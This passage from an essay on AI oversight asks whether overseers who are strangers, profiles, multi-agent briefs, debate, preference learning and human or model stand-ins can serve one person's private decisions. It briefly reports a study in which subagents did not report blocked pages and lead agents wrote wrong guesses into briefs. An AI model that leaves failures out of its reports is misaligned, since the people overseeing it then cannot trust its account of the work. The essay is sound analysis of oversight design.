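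An overseer comparing two answers for a stranger is in the same position as the judge without a profile. The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings. But the ratings for highly vulnerable clients fell for all three models and both subjects.

### Writing the person into the question

Defenders of interchangeable overseers can reasonably reply that the person's circumstances can be written into the question. "Should I have the surgery?" becomes "Should a 41-year-old who drives a taxi at night and has had dry eyes for three years have the surgery?" The answer no longer depends on who is asking, so any competent overseer can work on the question. Doctors do something similar when they write a referral letter, which lets a specialist form an opinion about a patient they have never met.

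In the earlier notation, T(q, p) is the right answer to question q for principal p. Let d(p) be p's profile. The defence works if there is a rule T* such that, for every principal,

T(q, p) = T*(q, d(p)).

For a profile to be enough, any two people who share it must need the same answer. If Carla and another driver have identical profiles but only one of them should have surgery, the profiles leave out something that matters.

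Even an incomplete profile can help a lot. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, tested six language models on 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. In one scenario, a 23-year-old with anxiety asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Each scenario has a ten-field profile of the person, with fields such as age, profession, health and emotional state. The models answered with and without the profile, and GPT-4o, which always had the profile, rated their answers from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.79 without the profile and 4.00 with it.

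GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with human annotators' ratings on a sample of 350 cases. However, two of the three qualities it rated were empathy and how well the answer fitted the person, and an answer written without any information about the person can hardly fit them. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better tailoring rather than safer advice.

The defence works only if someone knows which facts matter before splitting the question, the principal can put those facts into words, they fit into what an overseer is allowed to read, and the principal agrees to share them.

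### Knowing which facts matter

For a common operation, the clinic probably has a checklist that includes dry eyes, and Carla could fill it in before anyone splits her question. Many personal questions have no such checklist. Someone deciding whether to move abroad to look after a parent may learn only halfway through that their pension depends on where they live. By then, other overseers may have finished their work using a profile that omits the pension.

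Wu and colleagues also tested profiles limited to three of the ten fields. On 50 scenarios, choosing the fields at random gave erratic results, and some choices were no better than having no profile. Always using emotion, mental health and history of self-harm, the fields that had helped most on average, worked moderately well. Choosing different fields for each person worked best. But Wu and colleagues found the best choice by trying all 120 combinations and rating the resulting answers, so their method can't help someone who has to write a profile before the work begins.

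Overseers could instead ask for facts as they need them. Wu and colleagues built a system that requests one field at a time and stops when the model judges that it has enough information. It chooses its questions by looking up which ones worked best for similar requests. Average ratings rose from 2.86 to 3.77, with only 2.7 questions per person. But the system chose from the same ten fields, so it might find out that Carla's general health is good without asking about her eyes.

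An overseer also has to notice that something is missing. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 5,181 scenarios, each with a picture, a question and a user profile. For example, a user might ask about a dessert without mentioning a nut allergy. When the profile was hidden, the models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time instead of asking for more information, and models designed to reason at length were no better at recognising that information was missing. No model averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any subject without the profile, and all of them did much better with it.

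Sun and colleagues also trained a small monitor to predict when a model should ask for more context before answering. Given one request that needs more context and one that doesn't, the monitor ranks them correctly about 98% of the time. It produces only a risk score, so someone still has to work out what to ask.

The questions also add up across a tree. If overseers at 100 positions each asked Carla 2.7 questions, she would have to answer 270. Many would be repeats, so storing her answers where every overseer could see them would make sense.

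### Chorus and its fact board

Chorus, the crowd-run assistant, kept a store of this kind in its workers' shared notes. *Chorus* gives the example of Susan, who asks for birthday present ideas for a five-year-old. Suggestions costing more than $50 get few votes because the notes record, from an earlier conversation, that she usually spends about $20. In laboratory tests with 12 users and 100 workers, Chorus answered about 93% of queries appropriately. The tests covered general knowledge tasks, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would advise someone on a personal decision.

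*Is there anything else I can help you with?* describes the public launch of Chorus in May 2016. In the first month, 59 people held 320 conversations with it. Workers could read logs of the user's earlier conversations and a "fact board" for important details, such as the user's location. Any worker could post to the board, and nobody voted on the entries. One worker posted the letter "a" 50 times and "d" 30 times, and another entry read "user is dumb". This spam made it harder for other workers to keep track of the important facts. Users did not know about it, and they would not have known about a false entry about themselves either.

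The board did not give the workers a consistent identity. When users asked Chorus where it was, it told one the United Kingdom and another Florida. Workers also gave conflicting answers to subjective questions, such as who should be the Democratic presidential nominee. Facts about the user would not have resolved those conflicts.

The deployment was a weak test of shared memory. Conversations averaged less than 11 minutes, so the same workers could often stay to the end, and the board would have been most useful when a user came back. The researchers did not compare conversations with and without the board. Some users did bring relationship problems and other personal matters to this crowd of strangers.

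### What people can say and are willing to share

Carla can write "dry eyes" in a profile, but she would find it harder to describe how dry they are or how much glare she could tolerate on a wet road. She might recognise too much glare in a photograph without being able to describe the amount. She may also leave things out because she is used to them. If she has kept eye drops in the taxi for years, she may no longer think of her eyes as a problem. Overseers may also read her words differently, as Ought's judges did when they had to decide whether "kids" meant teenagers.

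People also leave out facts that would be easy to state. Wu and colleagues found that only 0.4% of the Reddit posts they searched revealed at least seven of the study's ten profile fields. Nobody had asked the writers for these details, so they might have given more if asked.

Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular users of language models to rank 14 facts on each health or financial topic by how likely they would be to mention them when asking for advice. Ten professionals ranked the same facts by how much they mattered for safe advice. The two groups' top fives had an average of 4.5 facts in common on health topics and 3.75 on financial ones. This is encouraging, but people may not actually share what they say they would.

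Even so, adding five facts to the question raised the rating for highly vulnerable clients only from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge who had not seen the profile. Each ranking was an average for a whole topic, so it would miss a fact that matters to only a few people, such as dry eyes.

Some principals will have good reasons to withhold personal information. For example, one Chorus worker falsely told a user that the system needed to verify the user's real name. Even if every overseer is honest, including a full profile on every page would reveal Carla's medical history to everyone who works on her question.

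*Context-maxxing* (Taylor and Krishna, 2026) explains that AI companies use what people tell their systems to improve their models, subject to the terms of service. Users of ChatGPT's free version allow this unless they change their settings. Taylor and Krishna recommend software that leaves people in control of this information. Such software would limit what companies learn about Carla, but human overseers would still have to see the facts they work with.

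### Fitting a profile into a small input

Low-bandwidth oversight, which protects overseers from manipulation by limiting what they read, leaves very little room for a profile. Christiano felt safe relying on about 10⁸ possible inputs, and the question and the profile have to share that allowance. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 2²⁰ possible combinations, and

10⁸ / 2²⁰ ≈ 95.

An overseer who receives all 20 facts can therefore receive only about 95 different questions. Each additional fact halves that number. With 26 facts there is room for only one question, and 27 facts alone exceed the limit.

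Real profiles need more than yes-or-no answers. Ten fields with five possible values each have about 9.8 million combinations, which leaves room for ten questions. Fourteen fields with four values each have about 268 million combinations, which don't fit. Designers could save some space by excluding combinations that never occur, such as a retired eight-year-old. But they could not safely exclude rare ones, because a person with a rare combination is especially likely to need an unusual answer. Christiano's higher figure of 10³⁰ inputs would leave plenty of room but would be less secure.

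Defenders can answer that nobody needs to read the whole profile. With the pointers described earlier, overseers can pass it along unread as #1 and look up one fact at a time. The answer to "Does #1 have dry eyes?" is a yes or a no, which takes up almost none of the allowance. This also protects her privacy, because each stranger learns only one thing about a person they can't identify. A thorough tree could check each of the 20 facts against each of its six questions. Those 120 checks might reveal that her dry eyes matter without anyone having to predict it.

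When no overseer knows all of a person's circumstances, nobody weighs them together. Suppose surgery would be worth 10 points to Carla if she didn't have dry eyes or drive at night, and each of these takes off 4 points. An overseer who sees only one of these facts calculates 10 − 4 = 6 and recommends surgery. Another overseer could subtract both deductions without seeing the facts behind them, but would get 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 and still recommend surgery. But dry eyes can make glare worse, and glare is most dangerous to someone who drives at night. If having both problems takes off another 5 points, the total is −3 and she should keep her glasses.

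Some overseer has to consider both facts at once to find this extra deduction. Twenty facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A tree could check every pair, and medical knowledge would rule out most of them, but someone has to design those checks. A doctor who knew Carla might see the connection immediately.

Without the security limit, space is not much of a problem. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) tests models with up to 256,000 tokens of background about a user, or roughly 190,000 words. But a model may not use the facts it has. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) found that models often gave unsafe answers even when given the user's profile. Their average safety score was 21.3%, rising to 28.0% when they first listed what they should avoid telling that user. With this extra step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.5%. All these models are now old, and the large gap between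 Claude and the average suggests that much of the failure came from the models rather than the profiles.

### Copies of one model with separate briefs

Language-model systems rely on the rewriting defence whenever a lead agent splits a task and writes a brief for each subagent. The subagents are often copies of one model, as in the recursive models described earlier, so apart from random variation they differ only in the text (the context) each has read.

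Designers of these systems have learned to give explicit instructions. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation in work tasks, requires lead agents to make every brief self-contained. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends stating the exact question, the permitted sources and when to stop and report uncertainty.

Dividing a task among agents that don't know the person's circumstances can work very well. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Each subagent could look up some of the companies without knowing who wanted the list or why.

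Short briefs caused trouble even on impersonal topics. When subagents were told to research "the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks that require all the agents to share the same context. Deciding what Carla should do may well be such a task, though looking up clinic prices for her is not.

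Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, gave models written instructions for parts of long tasks. A single agent either followed the instructions itself or passed each part to a subagent. The single agent did as well or better when the instructions rarely specified what information a subagent needed or what it should return, but the subagents did better when the instructions specified both. However, Piriyakulkij and colleagues derived these improved instructions from successful attempts at the same tasks, so they already knew which information mattered, whereas Carla has no successful attempt at her own decision to learn from.

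A lead agent can also write false information into a brief. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for sets of facts, such as the release years of five books or the growth rates of four countries. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In the other, a lead agent had to pass each item to a fresh copy of the same model, which returned only its final answer. Both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegating system 66%. When the lead agent could choose whether to delegate, accuracy fell to 64%.

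The lead agents often added wrong guesses to their briefs. One needed the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club* but told its subagent to look for a film. In another case, a website blocked a subagent from reading a page. The subagent did not report this, so the lead kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only somewhat.

A lead agent could make the same kind of mistake when describing Carla in a subquestion. If it called her "a healthy 41-year-old who drives for a living", the subagent could not tell that "healthy" was a guess. These four models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better briefs. But the tasks were also unusually easy to hand over, since a subagent looking up a book needed little more than its title.

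*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimated how often these handovers fail. In 1,012 records of multi-agent systems, about one brief in sixteen led to work that missed what the lead had asked for. If the failures are independent, three briefs in a row all succeed about 83% of the time. Information is also lost on the way back up. When a web search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it 57% of the time. Some of those results were probably not worth mentioning, so the figure may overstate how often agents drop something important.

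Some facts are also more likely to be lost than others. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) explains that what a system loses depends on how its rules for shortening text interact with the material. A summary that keeps only a trial's main findings will always omit the enrolment rule, no matter how many copies of the model read the trial.

*Multi-Agents* (Walden Yan, 2026) describes similar problems at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lead agents wrongly assume that their subagents have the same information they do, and a subagent's discoveries reach other agents only if designers arrange it. Cognition's earlier post, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, recommended giving each agent the full record of the work so far. Claude Code can do this with a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. A fork needs no brief, much as a copy of the principal in HCH needs no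 profile, but it has only what Carla has told the system about her circumstances. It also has to work with a long text, which splitting the task was partly meant to avoid.

Sometimes it helps if an overseer knows less. Yan found that Cognition's code reviewer worked best when it had not seen the conversation that produced the code. It could then question choices that the programming agent had accepted because the user asked for them. The programming agent, which had the user's instructions, decided which objections to act on. Carla's tree could divide the work similarly. Strangers who don't know how tired she is of her glasses might assess the trial more fairly, as long as someone who knows about her eyes also reads the rule on who could take part.

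## What happens when overseers weigh the options by their own values, and can the person supply the weights?

Suppose Carla's profile works perfectly, so every overseer knows about her dry eyes and her night shifts. They have all read the same trials and agree on how surgery would help and harm her. They can still give her the wrong answer, because they may care about different things.

The overseers score surgery and glasses from 0 to 10 on convenience, money and risk, with a higher risk score for the safer option. Surgery comes out 6 points ahead on convenience, 1 point ahead on money and 5 points behind on risk. To reach a verdict, an overseer multiplies each difference by a weight, which expresses how much that criterion matters, and adds up the results. A positive total favours surgery:

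| Whose weights | Convenience (+6) | Money (+1) | Risk (−5) | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool's average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +1.7 | Surgery |
| Carla's | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −2.2 | Glasses |

If individual overseers' totals follow a normal distribution around +1.7 with a standard deviation of 2, about 20% of them favour glasses, so a single stranger has a one in five chance of giving Carla the answer that suits her. The average of 25 strangers has a standard deviation of 2/√25 = 0.4, so it favours glasses about once in 100,000 tries. A majority vote of 25 would do so about once in 3,000. Ensembling, which Ought used against careless judges, reduces noise, but here only noise could have led the pool to Carla's answer.

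The average also hides the split among the 25 overseers, about five of whom would have chosen glasses. If they reported that split, Carla would learn that people who agree on the facts disagree about what to do, although she would still have to work out which group she agreed with.

### What a model learns from people who disagree

A model trained on the overseers' choices would learn from the same mixture of values. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when training ignores who made each judgment, the model learns to rank options by Borda count, the voting rule used in the earlier example of having surgery now, in a year or never.

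The training gives each option a a score u(a). It predicts that the share of people who prefer a to b is σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If p(a, b) is the true share, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every option a,

the sum of σ(u(a) − u(b)) over the other options b = the sum of p(a, b) over the same options.

The right-hand side is a's Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left-hand side rises with u(a), so an option with more total support must get a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate score for every option, and no information about the judge.

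Suppose 60% of judges rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda counts are:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2

B wins, although 60% of judges prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that about 58% prefer B to A, when only 40% do. One score per option can't fit all three comparisons, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score. A also beats C, so A wins every head-to-head contest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose such an option among Borda's known faults. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges may also have a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely ranked B last, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

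Real training departs from these assumptions. Halpern and colleagues explain that many developers replace divided votes with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, and A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the learned ranking also follows majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Real models also can't score every answer independently, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

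Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit a little, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

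More data would not fix this. Suppose half the people in one population would gain 3 points of satisfaction by switching from one option to another, and the other half would lose 1. In a second population, half would gain 1 point and half would lose 3. Both populations split evenly on which option they prefer, so comparisons can't distinguish them, although switching raises average satisfaction in the first and lowers it in the second. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the potential loss by dividing the best achievable average satisfaction by the average that a method delivers. In the worst case, this ratio for standard training methods is at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee.

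The learned ranking does match average satisfaction if the differences between judges act like independent noise with the same distribution for every option, which is the pool sense of interchangeable overseers. Differences in weights don't meet this condition, because someone who dreads risk marks down every operation but not glasses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. They tested the models on data in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, with nothing to mark which was which. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the mixture, so the models had detected the conflict. A model of this kind could flag Carla's question as one on which people disagree, but she would still have to say where she stands.

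### Asking Carla for her weights

One possible fix is to let other people find the facts and have Carla set the weights. Decision analysis divides the work this way. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, tells subject experts to rate how well each option performs without letting their own preferences affect the ratings. The people responsible for the decision supply the preferences.

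The guide warns against simply asking how important each criterion is. It recommends swing weighting, which would work as follows for Carla:

1. An analyst describes the worst and best levels on each scale. For risk, the worst might be permanent glare and the best no side effects at all.
2. Carla imagines an option that is at its worst on everything and chooses the one criterion she would most like to raise to its best level. This swing gets 100 points.
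3. She rates the other swings against it. If risk gets 100, she might give convenience 30 and money 15.
4. The analyst divides each rating by the total of 145, which gives about 0.7 for risk, 0.2 for convenience and 0.1 for money.

The swings matter because the right weight depends on the range its scale covers. Suppose the analyst redefines the bottom of the risk scale as Carla losing her sight. The actual difference in risk between surgery and glasses hasn't changed, but on the longer scale it shrinks from 5 points to 1. If Carla thinks only about the word "risk" and again says 0.7, the total becomes 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.7 = +0.6, and the recommendation changes to surgery. If she thinks about the swing, she will give risk a much higher weight, because avoiding blindness is worth more to her than avoiding glare, and the recommendation will stay the same.

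### A decision analyst's hip

In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (2012), Rex Brown describes applying decision analysis to a choice of his own. In 1989, at 55, he had to decide whether to have an arthritic hip replaced at once or wait about ten years. His impulse was to have the operation, but his surgeon advised him to wait.

Brown made the problem a case study for a middle-school course on decision-making. The surgeon supplied the factual judgements and Brown supplied the values. They compared the options on each criterion using one, two or three pluses or minuses, then added these up. Most of the pupils voted for an immediate operation, and by then Brown had reached the same conclusion. The surgeon admitted he had underplayed some considerations and agreed to operate.

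Brown also shows how numbers could express part of the argument. Suppose an immediate operation had a 40% chance of leading to a second one, which he valued at 50, and a 60% chance of lasting success, which he valued at 90. Operating would be worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74 on average, compared with 60 for waiting. A surgeon can estimate the probabilities, but only the patient can say how bad a second operation would be.

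The surgeon's change of mind suggests that his first advice reflected his own weights. But this is a single case, told by the man who made the decision, and the exercise led him to the option he had first felt inclined to choose. After some 50 years in the field, Brown thought that formal models had rarely brought people closer to their best private choice than unaided judgement had. His own analyses had mostly reassured people or helped them justify a decision.

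The hip turned out badly for a reason unrelated to the weights. The surgeon told Brown to avoid jolting it, and Brown was confident that he would follow this advice. Two months later he took a high-impact aerobics class, which dislodged the new hip, and 20 years later he still limped painfully. He blamed wishful thinking. Principals may know best what they care about but still predict their own behavior poorly, so overseers who accept Carla's weights should still check her forecasts. If she promises to use eye drops four times a day, figures on how many patients do so may be a better guide than her promise.

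### The traveller as judge

People can also supply their values without giving any numbers. In debate, a proposed way of supervising AI, two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judges which agent gave the most useful, true information. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?"

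One agent, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

If the judge is the person travelling, her verdict reflects her own tastes. She only has to compare two places after the agents have brought out the facts that matter, and she doesn't have to explain why she prefers beaches to glaciers or by how much. If both agents play perfectly, two statements are enough to find the best destination, because if the first agent named a worse place, the second could win by naming a better one.

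An ideal debate saves the traveller time because she makes only one comparison. Choosing among 1,000 destinations by comparing them in pairs, as Cotra's imaginary clones did with neighbourhoods, takes 999 comparisons over ten rounds, and each depends on her tastes.

The benefit disappears if somebody else judges. Irving and colleagues worry that people accept weak arguments for conclusions they already believe, and suggest, as one remedy, a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. Such a vote could help with the claim about passports, but it would replace the traveller's tastes in beaches and glaciers with those of the pool of judges. They also suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, which for a holiday would mean predicting one person's values.

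Debate also has trouble with weighing, because a debate follows one line of argument and Carla has to combine several considerations. Irving and colleagues propose that one agent summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the considerations can be added together, but are unsure whether it works otherwise. Carla's dry eyes and night driving can't be added together, since each makes the other worse.

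The holiday debate is a thought experiment. "AI safety via debate" reports one actual experiment, in which two programs revealed pixels from a handwritten digit to a third program, the judge, which had to identify the digit. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels and 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Every digit had a correct label that did not depend on the judge's tastes, so the result is not evidence about how well debate works for choosing a holiday.

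### How steady the weights are

Carla's weights are a good basis for advice only if she would give similar ones on another day or if the question were worded differently. The Government Analysis Function recommends asking people for a ranking first, because rankings tend to be highly repeatable, while direct ratings of how strongly people prefer something have limited repeatability.

A ranking would not settle Carla's question, however. Suppose she says only that risk matters most, then convenience, then money. Weights of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15 fit that order and give a total of +0.3, which favours surgery. Her own weights also fit that order, but they favour glasses. The result depends on how much more she cares about risk, and people repeat that kind of answer less reliably than a ranking.

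An analyst can check how much this matters. If Carla still gives convenience twice the weight of money, the total reaches zero when the weight on risk is about 0.46. If one method of asking gives 0.7 and another gives 0.6, she should keep her glasses either way. If the methods give weights ranging from 0.4 to 0.7, the choice of method may decide whether she has an operation. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, another British government guide, treats this kind of check as the most important thing the approach makes possible.

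Carla may also misunderstand the task. *An improvement to swing techniques for elicitation in MCDM methods* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2019) reports that decision-makers often find methods for eliciting weights difficult to understand. She could produce three precise-looking numbers that don't express her preferences. Even if she understands the task, she may misjudge how she will feel later. For example, part of the weight she gives to risk might come from a fear of surgery that would be gone a week after the operation. Brown thinks errors of this kind may be more serious than distorted beliefs about facts.

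Some decision theorists hold that people have no settled values to report, because they construct their values when somebody asks. Brown replies that a best choice requires only that the values exist at the moment of choosing, wherever they came from. This answers the claim that no best choice exists, but if the question helps to create the values, whoever words it still has some control over the answer.

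Unsteady weights are a reason to ask Carla in several ways and to tell her when her answers conflict, rather than to use the strangers' weights instead. The strangers' weights may shift with the wording just as much, and they won't have to live with the result.

### Values that may not be comparable

An additive formula gives each option a total, so it always ranks two options or declares a tie, but Carla's values may not fit either result. Suppose she considers surgery and glasses at length and can't say that either is better. If they were equally good for her, taking £50 off the price of surgery should make surgery the better option. If she still can't say which is better after the discount, the two weren't tied. She may not yet have worked out how much convenience would make up for a risk to her sight, or there may be no such amount. More questions would help in the first case, but in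 the second she could answer them only by inventing a number.

Irving and colleagues allow for this in the holiday debate. Alice can argue that the question has no confident answer because Bali and Alaska are "too dissimilar to compare". To defeat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali without a corresponding advantage of Alaska that the traveller can't weigh against it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward agents who admit ignorance and can justify it. But debate would be useless if agents learned to win every time by pleading ignorance, and a judge might not know when a confident answer had been possible.

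Decision analysts have tools that need less information from the principal. Carla could rule out any treatment with more than, say, a 1% chance of permanent glare, without deciding how much convenience would make up for glare. The Government Analysis Function also mentions outranking methods, for cases where strength on one criterion can't make up for weakness on another. These methods rank the options but don't measure how much better one is than the next.

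Carla could also give a range for each weight instead of a single number. If she would accept any weight on risk between 0.5 and 0.8, every weight in that range favours glasses. If the range extends down to 0.3, her stated values don't determine an answer. The overseers can then tell her what she would gain and lose with each option and let her choose. A vote among strangers would still produce a verdict, but it would rest on trade-offs she hasn't accepted.

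Sometimes a person can't supply weights because the formula is wrong. Carla might say she can't put a weight on convenience until she knows whether she could still drive at night, because life without glasses would be worth little to her if she lost her job. The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to ignore people who say "it depends", since the criteria may depend on each other too much for their scores to be added. The analyst could replace both criteria with one, such as how well Carla could live and work.

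### Who draws up the list

Weights can only apply to the options and criteria on the list. In 1961, Brown advised an executive at Stanley Tools on where to put the company's new regional headquarters in Europe. Brown recommended southern Germany, based on the economic criteria the executive had specified. The executive chose Geneva because it had an international school for his children. No weighting of the economic criteria could have accounted for the school, which the executive himself had left off the list.

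An analysis can also leave out options. When Brown analysed what to do about his hip, he treated waiting as a commitment to wait ten years, although he could have reconsidered at any time, for example if surgical methods improved. This made waiting look worse than it was. He judged that correcting the mistake would not have changed his decision, but in a closer case it could have. Whoever lists Carla's options might similarly leave out treating her dry eyes for a year and then deciding.

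The Borda example shows that the list of options can change the winner even when nobody's preferences change. B wins when C is on the list, but without C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 60 to 40. Near-copies of an option can also change the winner, as Halpern and colleagues explain. If the list contains four almost identical versions of A, each has a Borda count of 0.54 and B has 0.52, so a version of A now wins. A language model can easily produce four paraphrases of one piece of advice and only one version of another. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

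Debate gives the agents a reason to improve the list, since Bob can win by naming a better place than Alice did. But each agent has only one opening answer. If Alice abandons Alaska for Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob's answer, Bali, was already a good enough reply to Alaska. A perfect player would have started with Hawaii if it was the best choice. Weaker players may leave the traveller to choose between two places without ever mentioning the one she would have liked most.

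### Going back to the person

Asking Carla for her weights and then finding the option with the highest total looks a lot like the split Saunders warned against, in which one overseer describes the user's values and another works out what is best according to that description. Carla's description should contain fewer errors than a stranger's guess, but her weights may still be unstable and her list incomplete.

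These errors do more damage as the search gets wider. When the choice is between surgery and glasses, a missing criterion matters only if it would reverse that one comparison. But an overseer who follows Carla's instructions exactly and searches thousands of clinics and treatments for the highest total may find one that does well on convenience, money and risk at the expense of something nobody listed. For example, it might require two months abroad, away from her children.

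The overseers can reduce this danger by treating her weights as a first draft. They would show her the recommended option, the reasons for it and the closest alternatives, and let her add a criterion, change a weight or reject the result. Brown recommends reaching a decision in several ways, including by intuition, and reconciling the answers. The executive at Stanley Tools could correct the analysis because he still had the final say, whereas a system with authority to act on his stated criteria would have opened the office in Germany.

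Going back to Carla takes her time, and she might adjust her weights to get the answer she hoped for. The overseers can ask what changed her mind. If she can name something, as the executive could name the school, they should add it to the list and compare the options again. If she can't, they can show her both sets of weights and ask which she would stand by in a month.

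## Can someone or something stand in for the person?

Carla could set her weights in an evening, but she doesn't have time to answer the thousands of questions a large tree could involve. A stand-in would answer for her by predicting what she would say. An exact copy of her would be ideal, but nobody can make one. The realistic candidates are people who know her, strangers who have seen examples of her choices, and AI models with data about her.

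Researchers test all of these in much the same way. A person answers some questions, the stand-in predicts the answers without seeing them, and the researchers count the matches.

### What a match rate means

A stand-in, like the strangers in the experiment proposed earlier, can match most people's choices by always giving the most common answer. It would then be wrong about everyone who, like Carla, would choose differently. A match rate therefore means little until we know how often the most common answer would have matched. Carla needs a stand-in that can tell when she differs from other people.

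People also change their answers, so researchers often repeat the questions a couple of weeks later and divide the stand-in's match rate by the rate at which people match themselves. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a raw accuracy of about 0.72 and a normalised accuracy of 0.88 for one large dataset, which implies that people in it matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time (0.72/0.88 ≈ 0.82).

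Common answers may account for most of a score of 0.88, so it does not mean that the model has captured 88% of a person. The score can also exceed 1. Suppose Carla is asked on different days whether she would pay £100 more for a nearer clinic, and she says yes 90% of the time. Two of her answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a stand-in that always says yes matches her 90% of the time, for a normalised score of 0.90/0.82 ≈ 1.10. The stand-in is more reliable than Carla if her occasional no is a slip, but it makes her look more certain than she is if she says no because she is undecided.

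### People who know the principal

Most of the evidence about relatives comes from medicine. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient chose in advance, what the patient would have wanted. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and surrogates predicted their answers. The follow-up article *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* quotes one situation, in which a stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine.

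Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review of research relevant to dementia, found a similar median of 71%, with individual results ranging from 33% to 100%.

The evidence on whether talking helps is mixed. The dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with higher accuracy, and one of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about values. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites research in which such conversations mainly made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. Talking may therefore make a relative more confident without making them more accurate.

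A 2013 study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows that a high match rate can be misleading. In its first stroke scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates correctly predicted one of the five refusals.

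The researchers used a statistic called kappa to correct for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each say yes 97.5% of the time, independently of one another, agree about 95.1% of the time. The observed agreement was 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That was the highest kappa of the four scenarios, and the lowest was −0.02, for a choice about joining a clinical trial.

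Surrogates may err because they partly answer for themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may have come from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept. If Carla's sister is bolder than Carla, all her answers about risk may lean toward taking more of it than Carla would.

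A statistical model can also predict a person's wishes better than their partner can. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, one used data likely to be in medical records, and one added information about individual preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models beat the participants' partners. The demographic model's success suggests that knowing what similar people want can be more informative than living with someone. However, such a model gives the same answer for everyone with the same demographic data, so it can't distinguish Carla from another taxi driver of her age.

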